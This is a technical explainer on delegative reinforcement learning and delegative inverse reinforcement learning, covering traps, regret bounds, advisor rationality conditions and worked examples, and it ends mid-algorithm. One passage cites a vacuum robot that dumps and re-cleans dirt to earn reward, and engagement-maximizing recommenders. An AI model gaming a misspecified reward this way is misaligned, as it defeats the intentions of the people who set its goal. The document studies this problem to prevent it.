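# Delegative reinforcement learning and delegative inverse reinforcement learning

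## Learning by trial, irreversible mistakes and the help of an advisor

Delegative reinforcement learning (DRL) and delegative inverse reinforcement learning (DIRL) are two mathematical settings in which a learning agent may, on any step, let an advisor choose its next action. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of AI alignment, introduced both in 2017. In DRL the agent sees how much reward it earns and uses the advisor to avoid situations from which it could never recover. In DIRL the agent does not see the reward, so it must also infer its goal from the advisor's actions. The main theorems show that, under stated assumptions about the advisor, the agent does almost as well in the long run as an agent that knew its environment from the start, while delegating only a small share of its decisions.

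### Agents, rewards and regret

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial. An agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state and pays out a number (the reward), and the cycle repeats. Nobody tells the agent which actions are good, so it has to find out from the rewards. The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, writes in essence as

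$$M=(S,\;A,\;s_0,\;T,\;R).$$

Here $S$ is a finite set of states, $A$ is a finite set of actions and $s_0$ is the initial state. $T(t\mid s,a)$ is the probability of landing in state $t$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(s)$ is a reward between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that $T$ depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

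An agent that never stops could pile up an infinite total, so the theory shrinks later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The value of a run through states $s_0,s_1,s_2,\dots$ is

$$U=(1-\gamma)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n R(s_n).$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. The agent's horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter, is $1/(1-\gamma)=100$. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ in front of the sum only rescales it to lie between 0 and 1.

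Regret is the standard measure of how badly a learner has done. It compares the expected value of the agent's policy $\pi$ with that of the best policy for the same environment:

$$\mathrm{Reg}^{\pi}=\mathrm{EU}^{*}-\mathrm{EU}^{\pi}.$$

In this rescaled form, regret is a share of the largest total reward that any environment could give, and dividing by $(1-\gamma)$ converts it back into units of raw reward. An agent "learns" an environment when its raw regret grows more slowly than its horizon, so that the share lost shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. This is called sublinear regret. Linear regret means that the agent loses some fixed share however long it has to learn. Well-known algorithms achieve sublinear regret on a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. This is possible because a bad pull wastes only that pull and doesn't change what the other levers pay.

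### Two environments with the actions swapped

Some mistakes reduce reward for more than one step. Kosoy gives a minimal example. The agent starts in state $s_1$, where each time it takes action $a$ it receives a reward of 1 and stays there. If it ever takes action $b$, it moves to state $s_2$ and receives 0 forever, whatever it does. State $s_2$ is a trap because linear regret is certain once the agent reaches it. A second environment is identical except that $a$ and $b$ are swapped, and the agent does not know which of the two it is in.

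No learning algorithm can cope with both, and the reason takes only a few lines. Before its first action the agent has seen nothing that differs between the environments, so its first choice must follow the same probabilities in each. Say that it takes $b$ with probability $p$. In the first environment it then falls into the trap with probability $p$ and forfeits everything after the first step, a share $\gamma$ of the total, so its regret is at least $p\gamma$. In the second environment the same reasoning gives at least $(1-p)\gamma$. The two figures add up to $\gamma$, and therefore one of them is at least $\gamma/2$. With a horizon of 100 steps that is 49.5 units of reward lost out of 100, and with a horizon of 1,000 it is 499.5 out of 1,000. More time doesn't help, and neither does a cleverer algorithm, because the only informative experiment is the one that may be fatal. (Other authors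 prefer a "heaven or hell" form of the example, in which one action leads to the best state forever and the other to the worst.)

Most reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem in one of two ways. The first is to assume that the environment has no traps, so the agent can recover from any action. The resulting guarantees are sound, but an agent designed to rely on them has no reason to avoid untested actions, and in an environment that does contain a trap, it will eventually try an action that leads into it.

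Another approach divides time into episodes. In the simpler version, the environment resets to its initial state at the end of each episode, so a trap affects the agent only until the end of that episode. The subtler version has no reset and changes the definition of regret. It measures regret in each episode against a rival that behaved exactly as the agent did in all earlier episodes and behaves optimally in the current one. In the example with the swapped actions, if the agent falls into $s_2$ in the first episode, the rival also begins the second episode in $s_2$. Both earn 0, so the episode adds nothing to the regret. The agent's regret stops growing after one episode, so by this measure it has learned successfully. That seems an odd use of the word "learned", since the agent earns nothing for the rest of time.

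[Correction: the last sentence above should read only "By this measure it has learned successfully."]

Kosoy points out that algorithms with sublinear regret over broad enough classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they include a phase of random exploration. For example, if one of two actions is fatal and an agent picks between them at random on 1% of its steps, it takes the fatal action on 0.5% of its steps, and its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is below 1%. That may be acceptable in a video game, but not for a spacecraft or in surgery, unless a simulator reproduces the real task closely enough to train in.

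Caution alone also fails. A Bayesian agent starts with probabilities over hypotheses about its environment (the prior), revises them as it observes (the posterior), and takes the action with the highest expected value. Suppose the example has a third action that gives a reward of 0.6 and changes nothing, and the agent considers the two environments equally likely. Trying $a$ or $b$ has an expected value of about 0.5, so the agent takes the third action. That action looks the same in both environments, so the posterior stays at one half and the agent repeats its choice forever, getting 0.4 less per step than it could in either environment. Kosoy calls this kind of failure "Bayesian paranoia" in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the post that introduced DIRL. The agent reasons correctly, but it doesn't know which environment it is in and cannot safely find out by itself.

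For many tasks a person already knows the fact. An engineer could write it into the prior, but human knowledge is often intricate and partly intuitive, so Kosoy prefers to keep a person in the loop. The theorems still assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. In the swapped-actions example, this holds if the hypotheses include both environments. The guarantee does not apply if the true environment is a third one that is not among them.

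### When the agent must also learn the goal

So far we have taken the reward as given, but in practice somebody has to write it down, and people do this badly. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. Its best policy is to repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the commercial example of recommendation systems that maximize engagement and thereby promote polarizing or addictive content. Better optimization makes such failures worse, because a stronger system exploits more of the differences between the stated goal and the intended one.

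Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs the usual problem backwards: given someone's behaviour, find the reward that the behaviour serves. A common version allows for a demonstrator who makes mistakes. If $\theta$ stands for the goal and $Q(s,a;\theta)$ for the long-run value of action $a$ in state $s$ under that goal, the demonstrator acts with probabilities

$$P(a\mid s,\theta)\propto e^{\beta Q(s,a;\theta)}.$$

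At $\beta=0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the optimum. Suppose an observer wonders whether a colleague wants coffee or tea, and the right machine is worth 1 more than the wrong one. With $\beta=2$, one trip to the coffee machine multiplies the odds that the colleague wants coffee by $e^2\approx7.4$, and three independent trips multiply them by about 400. This inference depends on the assumed link between goals and actions. With enough data an agent can learn how its environment works, but, as Hadfield-Menell stresses, no amount of data identifies the goal without such an assumption. A colleague at the coffee machine may want coffee, or may want tea and be very bad at finding it.

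Plain IRL has two further flaws, according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A robot that copied the reward of a person who likes coffee would try to get coffee for itself, but this is easy to fix by making the person's reward the robot's objective. The harder flaw is that efficient behaviour often teaches the robot little about the person's reward. Their answer, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the parameter $\theta$ that determines it. In one of their examples, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. Let $\theta=0.52$, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. A human who considers only the value of their own two items makes two paperclips.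 The robot infers that the human strongly prefers paperclips and makes 90, worth 46.8. A human who makes one of each gives up 0.04 on their own items but can signal that they value the two kinds almost equally, and the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the best joint behaviour needs to depend only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later reduced the computation needed to find this behaviour by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. DIRL is a special case of CIRL in which the advisor knows both the environment and the reward and the agent knows neither. However, its theorem assumes that the advisor's behaviour meets a certain standard, and does not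 require the advisor to teach.

### The delegation step

Delegation adds one action, written $\bot$, to the agent's set of actions $A$. When the agent takes $\bot$, the advisor picks an action $b$ from $A$, and $b$ affects the environment exactly as if the agent had taken it. The agent then observes both $b$ and the new state.

One such step is enough in the case of the swapped actions. Suppose the advisor never enters a trap and the agent knows this. The agent delegates, sees the advisor take $a$, and rules out the environment in which $a$ is fatal. From then on it takes $a$ without help. This inference works because each of the agent's hypotheses describes the advisor as well as the environment. If the advisor chose by coin toss in both environments, its choice would not help the agent tell them apart, and the advisor might fall into the trap.

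Delegating every step doesn't solve the problem either, because a safe advisor may still perform poorly. On a row of slot machines no lever is a trap, so an advisor who pulls levers at random is safe, but an agent that always deferred to it would earn the average payout across the levers rather than the payout of the best lever. The agent has to start choosing actions itself at some point, and the difficulty is deciding when.

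The idea of asking an advisor for help predates the theorems. Clouse (1996) studied it under the name "ask for help" in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, a dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst that Kosoy cites with the date 1997. Clouse tried two rules for when to ask. Under one, the learner spread its requests evenly over training. Under the other, it asked when its value estimates for the available actions were close together, which Clouse took as a sign of uncertainty. The second rule works poorly in mazes, where one wrong turn does little harm and the true values are close, so a learner may keep asking about choices it already understands. Close estimates are also a poor guide to danger, because a learner can be confident and wrong about an action it has never tried. Kosoy knew of no earlier regret bound for this setting.

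Kosoy's own work began with the DIRL post in July 2017. It covered very general environments but required much of the advisor, whose choices had to favour better actions and grow more careful as the horizon lengthened. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 5 October 2017) made the reward visible to the agent and restricted the environment to finite MDPs. These restrictions allowed weaker requirements for the advisor, which had only to avoid traps and take a nearly optimal action with some minimum probability. Posts in November 2017 covered catastrophes that the advisor could not prevent alone, corruption of the advisor, and environments in which DRL fails. The 2019 paper, written for a workshop on safe machine learning, gave the DRL theorem in its most explicit form. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate,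 announced it in *New paper* (2019), which says that the paper omitted the results on corruption for lack of space.

### What counts as evidence

This literature relies mainly on proofs. A proved regret bound holds for every environment and advisor that meet its conditions, which no amount of testing could establish. The proof does not show whether a real operator meets those conditions. MIRI concedes that the models make "many unrealistic simplifying assumptions", and *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes its own assumption about the advisor as unrealistically strong.

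The two-state example with swapped actions is a counterexample to any claim that an unaided learner can always avoid linear regret. It does not show how often real tasks contain such a pair of indistinguishable choices.

Experiments measure what the theorems specify only loosely, especially how often a working system asks for advice. In *Ask-AC* (2022), an agent that requested advice only in states it was uncertain about asked 11.5 times, compared with 21.7 for a heuristic rule and 100 for a method under continuous supervision. *Ask-AC* then tested the agent without the ability to ask, to check that it had learned the task and not just to rely on the advisor. These counts apply only to the tasks and advisor in the trial, and a low count is not evidence of safety in a task with a trap that the trial did not include.

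It remains unclear whether a human operator, who knows only part of the world and might be misled by a capable system, could serve as the advisor at all. The other methods can help answer this question but cannot settle it, so researchers have mostly had to rely on argument.

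## A theorem for an agent that must learn the goal from the advisor

Kosoy's DIRL theorem shows that if the advisor meets a certain condition, the share of available value the agent loses approaches zero as its horizon grows, even though the agent never sees its reward.

### Environments without repeating states

In DIRL, an environment $\mu$ gives the probability of each possible next observation, given the whole history $h$ of past actions and observations and the next action. The environment need not be an MDP, so situations need not recur, and an action's effect may depend on something the agent did 10,000 steps earlier. A reward function $r$ assigns each history a number between 0 and 1. The value of a run is the discounted total from the previous section with $\gamma=e^{-1/t}$, so the horizon is very nearly $t$.

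The advisor knows both $\mu$ and $r$ but acts only on the steps that the agent hands over, unlike the human in the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined. Because the reward is hidden, an agent that acts alone can never distinguish two hypotheses with the same environment but different goals, and it can do so only by observing the advisor's choices.

Amin, Jiang and Singh study a related problem in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent acts for a person in a sequence of tasks and tries to minimize the number of tasks in which it surprises the person by acting worse than they would have. After each surprise, the person demonstrates the behaviour they wanted. In DIRL, the advisor helps before the agent makes a mistake, which matters a good deal if the mistake is permanent.

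### What "learnable" means

An agent in this theory has a separate policy $\pi_t$ for every horizon $t$. Such a family of policies learns a class of hypotheses if, for every hypothesis $\upsilon$ in the class,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left(\mathrm{EU}^{*}_{\upsilon}(t)-\mathrm{EU}^{\pi_t}_{\upsilon}(t)\right)=0.$$

A class is learnable if some family learns it. The two environments with swapped actions form an unlearnable class. Adding an advisor can make such a class learnable, because the advisor may act differently under each hypothesis even if everything else the agent could safely try would have the same results.

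Kosoy proves two general facts about this definition. One is that a countable class is learnable if every finite subset of it is, because the agent can consider a few hypotheses at short horizons and add more as the horizon lengthens.

The other fact is that if a countable class is learnable, the Bayes-optimal agent learns it under any prior that gives every hypothesis in the class nonzero probability. To see why, note that some finite set of hypotheses carries all but at most $\varepsilon$ of the prior. At a long enough horizon, a policy that learns the class loses at most $\varepsilon$ on each of these hypotheses and at most 1 on each of the rest, so its average loss under the prior is at most $2\varepsilon$. The Bayes-optimal policy minimizes average loss, so its average is also at most $2\varepsilon$. If the true hypothesis has prior probability $p$, its loss on that hypothesis is therefore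 at most $2\varepsilon/p$, which goes to zero with $\varepsilon$.

So one successful policy, however contrived, is enough to show that Bayesian agents succeed, and Kosoy proves the DIRL theorem by exhibiting one.

### How rational the advisor has to be

Write $V_t(h)$ for the best value obtainable from history $h$ onwards, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $Q_t(h,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. The difference $V_t(h)-Q_t(h,a)$ is the loss from taking $a$. An advisor that takes $a$ with probability $\alpha(a\mid h)$ is strictly $\beta$-rational if, for every history and every action,

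$$\alpha(a\mid h)\;\le\;\exp\!\big[\beta\,\big(Q_t(h,a)-V_t(h)\big)\big]\;\max_{b}\,\alpha(b\mid h).$$

In words: take the action that the advisor favours most. Any other action may occur at most $e^{-\beta\times\text{loss}}$ times as often. (Plain $\beta$-rationality also allows for corrupt states, a part of the definition that *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* later replaced with a more general one while keeping the same requirement on $\beta$.)

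If we apply the inequality to the favourite action, that action's loss must be zero. So the advisor may make plenty of mistakes, but its most likely action in every situation must be optimal. This strong assumption means that the agent can become more reliable than the advisor by always doing what the advisor does most often, but it doesn't have to discover anything the advisor would usually get wrong.

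The theorem requires $\beta$ to grow faster than $t^{2/3}$. An advisor can meet this condition while often making small mistakes, as long as it almost never makes disastrous ones. Value is rescaled by the horizon, so losing one full unit of reward on one step lowers it by only about $1/t$, while falling into a trap can lower it by close to 1. For example, if $t=1{,}000$ and $\beta=100$, the advisor may lose a unit of reward about 90% as often as it takes the best action, since $e^{-0.1}\approx0.90$. For a trap that forfeits all value, the ratio drops to $e^{-100}$, or about $4\times10^{-44}$.

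A soft maximizer, which chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, satisfies the inequality exactly. Suppose that its $\beta$ is a constant $c$ when losses are measured in ordinary units of reward. A rescaled loss $L$ is about $tL$ of these units, so the advisor takes an action with that loss $e^{-ctL}$ times as often as the best one. In rescaled units, then, $\beta=ct$, which is large enough because it grows faster than $t^{2/3}$.

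### When the agent asks and when it acts

The policy in Kosoy's proof starts with $N$ hypotheses, each with probability $1/N$. Each hypothesis specifies an environment, a goal and an advisor who is $\beta$-rational for that environment and goal. On each step, the agent does the following.

It first updates its posterior on what it has just observed, including the advisor's action if it delegated. It sets to zero the probability of any hypothesis that has dropped to $t^{-1/3}$ or below, and rescales the others. (If something happens that all the surviving hypotheses rule out, it goes back to equal probabilities.) Next it computes the expected loss of each action, which is the action's loss under each surviving hypothesis, weighted by the posterior. If the smallest expected loss is below the threshold

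$$\varepsilon_t=\frac{1}{\beta\,t^{1/3}},$$

the agent takes that action. Otherwise it delegates.

Suppose the agent is laying out a garden for an advisor who wants either vegetables or flowers. At each early decision, one action suits vegetables and the other suits flowers, and choosing the wrong one loses 20% of the value still to come. Both goals are equally likely at first, and the advisor picks the action that suits the true goal with probability 0.9. Each time the advisor picks the vegetable action, the odds that the advisor wants vegetables grow by a factor of $0.9/0.1=9$. If the advisor keeps picking it, the agent's position is as follows:

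| Consistent delegations | Probability of the wrong goal | Expected loss of the better action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.020 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.0024 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 0.00027 |

With a loss threshold of 0.01, the agent stops asking after two delegations and plants vegetables, but with a threshold of 0.001 it asks a third time. If the advisor's second choice contradicts the first, the odds return to even, as in the top row of the table. The odds depend on one action's lead over the other, meaning how many more times the advisor has chosen it. Reaching a lead of two takes 2.4 delegations on average, and the agent then settles on the wrong goal once in 82 cases. A lead of three takes 3.7 delegations on average and is wrong once in 730.

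We can also take the threshold from the proof. An advisor who errs in one case out of ten when 20% of the value is at stake is $\beta$-rational for $\beta$ up to about 11. At a horizon of 8,000 steps, the agent drops a hypothesis when its probability falls to 5% and acts when the expected loss is below 0.0045, so two consistent delegations are enough. A longer horizon makes the agent more cautious. At a million steps, the thresholds are 1% and 0.0009, and the agent needs three consistent delegations.

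The example makes the theorem look better than it is in one respect, because it keeps the advisor's accuracy at 90% whatever the horizon, while the theorem requires an advisor who improves as the horizon grows. At a horizon of 8,000, $\beta$ should be roughly 400 or more, since $t^{2/3} = 400$. With $\beta = 400$, an advisor could be wrong one time in ten only on choices worth at most 0.55% of the remaining value, or about 44 units of reward. On a choice worth 20% of the remaining value, the advisor could take the wrong action at most $e^{-80}$ times as often as the right one.

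### The theorem and the exponent 2/3

The full theorem applies to any countable list of hypotheses $\upsilon_1,\upsilon_2,\dots$, each an environment with a goal. If each $\upsilon_k$ has an advisor $\alpha_k$ who is $\beta$-rational for it, with $\beta(t)/t^{2/3}\to\infty$, then the class of all $\upsilon_k$, each paired with its advisor, is learnable. By the fact about Bayesian agents above, a Bayes-optimal agent whose prior covers the class also learns it, without explicit thresholds.

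The main step of the proof shows why delegation can't go on for long. If the advisor would behave the same way under every surviving hypothesis, its favourite action would be optimal under all of them. That action would have an expected loss of zero, so the agent would take it instead of delegating. The agent therefore delegates only when the hypotheses disagree about what the advisor will do, which means it learns something from the advisor's response.

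Kosoy makes this quantitative. If every action has an expected loss of at least $\varepsilon$, and every surviving hypothesis has a probability of at least $\beta\varepsilon$, then the advisor's choice carries on average at least

$$\frac{(1-1/e)^2}{8\,|A|^2}\,(\beta\varepsilon)^2$$

of information about which hypothesis is true, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The minimum probability is needed for this step, and it is why the agent drops unlikely hypotheses. With $N$ equally likely hypotheses there is only $\ln N$ of information to gain in total. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most a constant times $1/(\beta\varepsilon)^2$.

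The choice of threshold is now a matter of balancing two costs. Leave the exponent open and set $\varepsilon=\beta^{-1}t^{-1/x}$. The agent acts alone on most of the roughly $t$ steps that matter and loses at most $\varepsilon$ on each, which adds up to about

$$t\cdot\beta^{-1}t^{-1/x}=\beta^{-1}t^{\,1-1/x}.$$

It delegates about $t^{2/x}$ times. Each delegation costs about $\beta^{-1}$, because a $\beta$-rational advisor makes large mistakes very rarely, and its small mistakes are cheap. (The product of a loss $L$ and the factor $e^{-\beta L}$ is never more than $1/(e\beta)$.) Delegation therefore costs about $\beta^{-1}t^{2/x}$ altogether. A stricter threshold lowers the first cost and raises the second, and the best compromise is where the two exponents are equal:

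$$1-\frac1x=\frac2x\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x=3.$$

Both losses are then about $\beta^{-1}t^{2/3}$, which goes to zero exactly when $\beta$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$. With $x=2$ the loss from delegation would be $\beta^{-1}t$, and the advisor's $\beta$ would have to grow faster than $t$. With $x=4$ the loss from acting alone would be $\beta^{-1}t^{3/4}$.

A further loss comes from the chance that the agent drops the true hypothesis. The agent can drop at most $N-1$ hypotheses, each only when that hypothesis has probability at most $t^{-1/3}$, so this chance is at most $(N-1)t^{-1/3}$, which also vanishes as $t$ grows.

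For the soft maximizer with $\beta=ct$, the share of value lost shrinks like $t^{-1/3}$, which means a regret of order $t^{2/3}$ in units of reward over a horizon of $t$. Kosoy adds that the theorem still holds if each delegation carries a penalty. If the penalty is one unit of reward, for instance, the total penalty is also of order $t^{2/3}$, and its share of the total reward still goes to zero.

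### An advisor who might fall into the trap

An obvious objection is that a soft maximizer gives every action some probability, including the fatal one. An agent that relies on such an advisor to keep it out of traps therefore has a fixed, positive probability of falling into one, which makes its regret linear.

Kosoy answers that the objection would hold for a single policy used at every horizon. If such a policy has a chance $p$ of ending in the trap, its expected loss over $t$ steps grows like $pt$. In DIRL, however, both the agent's policy and the advisor's depend on $t$, so the chance is a function $p(t)$ that falls as the horizon grows. Suppose that the trap reduces the value by a share $D$. One delegation leads into it with probability at most $e^{-\beta D}$, and the agent delegates on the order of $t^{2/3}$ times. Since $\beta$ outgrows $t^{2/3}$, the product of this probability and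 the number of delegations goes to zero very fast. Rescaled value lies between 0 and 1, so the agent can lose at most 1 in a trap, and it can accept a small risk of that without asking the advisor on every step forever.

I think the reply is mathematically correct, but it shifts the burden to the advisor. An advisor whose choices will shape a million steps has to be far more careful with each dangerous choice than one whose choices will shape a thousand. Whether people behave like that, or fit any known model of rationality, is a separate dispute.

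One of Kosoy's examples shows what the advisor must do and what the agent gains over it. Of three actions, the fatal one leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever, the useless one gives 0 for the current step and does no other harm, and the best one gives 1. The agent doesn't know which action is which, so it has six hypotheses. Let $t$ be a million and $\beta$ be 20,000. The advisor then takes the fatal action at most $e^{-20{,}000}$ times as often as the best one, but it may take the useless action 98% as often. An advisor that does so earns about 0.505 per step, so an agent that always deferred to it would lose nearly half the value.

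Suppose the agent instead watches 40,000 choices. The best action should then be ahead of the useless one by about 400, against a typical random fluctuation of 200, so the leading action is the best one about 98% of the time. If the agent takes the leading action from then on, it loses only what it lost while watching, about 2% of the value. In this example all the watching comes at the start, because there is only one situation to learn about. In a richer environment, the agent may act alone for a long stretch and then start asking again when it reaches a choice on which its hypotheses disagree.

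### An advisor who has only beliefs

The setup so far assumes that the advisor knows the true environment, which no human operator does. Kosoy accepts that this is unrealistic, but the swapped actions show that the agent needs some source of knowledge about the traps. It is more reasonable to require the agent to do as well as possible in the advisor's own judgment.

Kosoy's first corollary shows that it does. Let the advisor have a goal $r$ and beliefs $\xi$, which assign a probability to each of several environments $\mu_k$. The advisor need not be $\beta$-rational for the true environment, only for the mixture of all of them weighted by $\xi$. Here the generality of DIRL pays off. A mixture of MDPs is usually not an MDP, because each observation shifts the weights and so changes what will probably happen next in the same state. It is still an environment in the broader sense, since predictions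 there may depend on the whole history, and so the main theorem applies to it directly. The result is

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\Big(\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{k\sim\xi}\big[\mathrm{EU}^{\pi}_{\mu_k,r}(t)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{k\sim\xi}\big[\mathrm{EU}^{\text{agent}}_{\mu_k,r}(t)\big]\Big)=0.$$

The first term is the best that any policy could achieve on average if the advisor's beliefs were right. The agent matches it in the long run.

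In the earlier example of two environments with swapped actions, suppose the advisor assigns 80% probability to the one in which $a$ is safe. Under these beliefs, $a$ is worth about 0.8 and $b$ about 0.2. The agent delegates, sees the advisor choose $a$, and chooses $a$ from then on. By the advisor's own estimate, there is a 20% chance that it was wrong and the agent is in the trap. No agent with only the advisor's information could have done better on average.

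The corollary also assumes that the agent's prior treats the advisor's beliefs as calibrated. If the agent learned that the advisor assigns 80% probability to an environment, it would assign 80% to that environment too. An agent with an overconfident advisor would therefore become overconfident as well.

Sometimes the agent can do better than "optimal by the advisor's beliefs". A second corollary shows that if the environments the advisor considers possible form a learnable class by themselves, the agent approaches the true optimum in each of them. A row of slot machines is an example. The advisor does not need to know which lever pays best, because once the agent knows that the advisor cares about payouts, it can find the best lever without risk.

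### What the agent learns, and what the proof leaves out

The agent learns enough about the goal to act well, which can be much less than the full reward function. Suppose the gardener's advisor wants vegetables either to eat or to sell, and the same planting is best for both purposes. The agent may give each purpose a 50% probability and never ask which is right, because planting vegetables has no expected loss under either. If the best action in a later decision about the harvest depends on the purpose, the expected loss of every action rises and the agent delegates. When the same actions are always best under two reward functions, the agent may never learn which one is correct, but this causes no loss.

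The theorem does not account for the agent's computation. To decide whether to delegate, the agent must know the optimal value of every action under every hypothesis. If the environment's states never repeat, finding these values can require planning over whole histories. With two actions and two possible observations, there are about a trillion histories of length 20.

The constants are large as well. For a finite list of $N$ hypotheses, Kosoy's proof gives a regret, averaged over the hypotheses, of at most

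$$\left(1+\frac1t+\frac{8\,|A|^3\ln N}{e\,(1-1/e)^2}\right)\frac{t^{2/3}}{\beta}+\frac{N-1}{t^{1/3}}.$$

With two actions, two hypotheses and a soft maximizer with $\beta=t$, the bound is about $43/t^{1/3}$. Regret can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until the horizon passes roughly 79,000 steps, and it guarantees a loss below 10% only from about 79 million steps. With 1,000 hypotheses, the 10% threshold rises to nearly 3 trillion. These worst-case guarantees are probably very loose, given that the agent in the garden needed only two or three consistent answers. For an infinite list of hypotheses, the theorem gives only the limit and no rate. The rate depends on the agent's prior in a way that Kosoy left for later work.

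## The delegating algorithm when the reward is visible, on a worked example

A DIRL agent never sees its reward, so it needs an advisor whose most likely action is always optimal. A DRL agent sees the reward in each state and needs the advisor only to learn which actions are safe, so a careful but mediocre advisor is good enough. The algorithm in Kosoy's 2019 paper is short, and an example with three actions shows how it works.

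### Three actions and two hypotheses

Suppose an agent starts in a middling state, which pays 0.5 per step. There is also a good state that pays 1 and a trap that pays 0. Action $c$ always leads to the middling state. Of the other two actions, one leads to the good state and the other to the trap, and the agent has two hypotheses about which is which:

| | Action $a$ | Action $b$ | Action $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
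| Hypothesis 1 | good state | trap | middling state |
| Hypothesis 2 | trap | good state | middling state |

The actions have the same effects in the good state as in the middling one, and no action leads out of the trap. The advisor knows which action leads to the good state but takes it only 10% of the time. Otherwise the advisor takes $c$, and never the fatal action. (The example and its figures are not from Kosoy's paper. They follow from its definitions by direct calculation.)

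The general setting has finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. The $N$ hypotheses share the same states, actions, initial state and reward function, so the agent knows the reward of every state from the start. Hypothesis $k$ consists of transition probabilities $T^k$ and an advisor policy $v^k$, where $v^k(x\mid s)$ is the probability that the advisor takes action $x$ if the agent delegates in state $s$. In the 2019 paper this probability depends only on the current state, so the advisor's behavior does not change through learning or fatigue. Kosoy's more general October 2017 post let the advisor's choice depend on the whole history.

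The agent begins with probability $1/N$ on each hypothesis. If it delegates in state $s$, the advisor takes $x$, and the new state is $t$, it updates by Bayes' rule:

$$P(k\mid x,t)\;\propto\;P(k)\;v^k(x\mid s)\;T^k(t\mid s,x).$$

If the agent takes $x$ itself, the factor $v^k(x\mid s)$ drops out. In the example, seeing the advisor take $c$ does not help the agent distinguish the hypotheses, because it has probability 0.9 under both. Seeing the advisor take $a$ has probability 0.1 under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2, so seeing it once rules out hypothesis 2.

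### What makes an advisor sane

The definition of a sane advisor depends on what an action costs in the long run. Let $Q^0(s,a)$ be the limit, as $\gamma$ approaches 1, of the action value $Q$ from the previous section, with the state $s$ in place of the history. Kosoy's paper uses two sets of actions:

- $\mathcal A^0(s)$ contains the actions with the highest $Q^0(s,a)$. These are the safe actions, which lose no value in the long run.
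- $\mathcal A^\star(s)$ contains the actions that are optimal for every $\gamma$ close enough to 1.

An advisor $v$ is $\epsilon$-sane if, in every state $s$,

$$v(a\mid s)>0\;\Rightarrow\;a\in\mathcal A^0(s),\qquad\text{and}\qquad v(a^\star\mid s)>\epsilon\ \text{ for some } a^\star\in\mathcal A^\star(s).$$

The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and always has a probability greater than $\epsilon$ of taking an optimal action.

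In the middling state under hypothesis 1, with $\gamma=0.999$, action $a$ has a value of 0.9995, $c$ has 0.9990 and $b$ has 0.0005. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the values of $a$ and $c$ approach 1, while that of $b$ approaches 0. So $a$ and $c$ are safe, although only $a$ is optimal. Taking $c$ once loses half a unit of reward, since the agent can move to the good state on the next step. An agent that takes $c$ forever loses half of the total reward, but it could stop at any step. The advisor in the example is therefore $\epsilon$-sane for any $\epsilon$ below 0.1, however poor its results.

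The safety condition covers any irreversible loss that the hypotheses describe. MIRI points out that it also protects against harmful self-modifications, which are changes an agent makes to itself that ruin its later behaviour.

Kosoy's October 2017 post set a slightly weaker requirement for the advisor's good action, which could fall short of the optimum by an amount that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. At $\gamma=0.999$, collecting rewards of 0 and then 1 instead of 1 and then 0 loses only 0.001 units, and an action that lost no more than that still counted as good.

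The advisor in the example would not work in DIRL because its favourite action, $c$, is not optimal. A DIRL agent would see the advisor take $c$ nine times out of ten and infer that the advisor likes the middling state best. A DRL agent doesn't make this mistake because it knows that the good state gives twice as much reward.

The DRL condition also stays the same at every horizon, while DIRL needs a more careful advisor for longer horizons. However, DRL is stricter about traps, since an $\epsilon$-sane advisor must have exactly zero probability of taking a fatal action, while DIRL allows a minute probability.

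### The algorithm, line by line

Besides the hypotheses, the algorithm has two parameters, an interval length $T$ and a probability threshold $\eta$. A hypothesis is "live" while the agent gives it a probability above zero. In outline, the agent does the following:

```
belief(k) = 1/N for every hypothesis k
repeat forever:
    draw a hypothesis j at random, with probability belief(j)
    repeat T times:
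        if j is still live:
            action = the best action in this state under j
            if v_k(action | state) = 0 for any live k:
                action = delegate
        else:
            action = any action with v_k(action | state) > 0 for every live k
                     (delegate if there is none)
        take the action and observe the result
        update belief by Bayes' rule
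        set belief(k) to 0 wherever it is below eta, and rescale the rest
```

**Drawing a hypothesis.** The agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to the probabilities it currently assigns, and plans as if that hypothesis were true. This is posterior sampling, often called Thompson sampling. Kosoy adapts a version by Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) that has no advisor.

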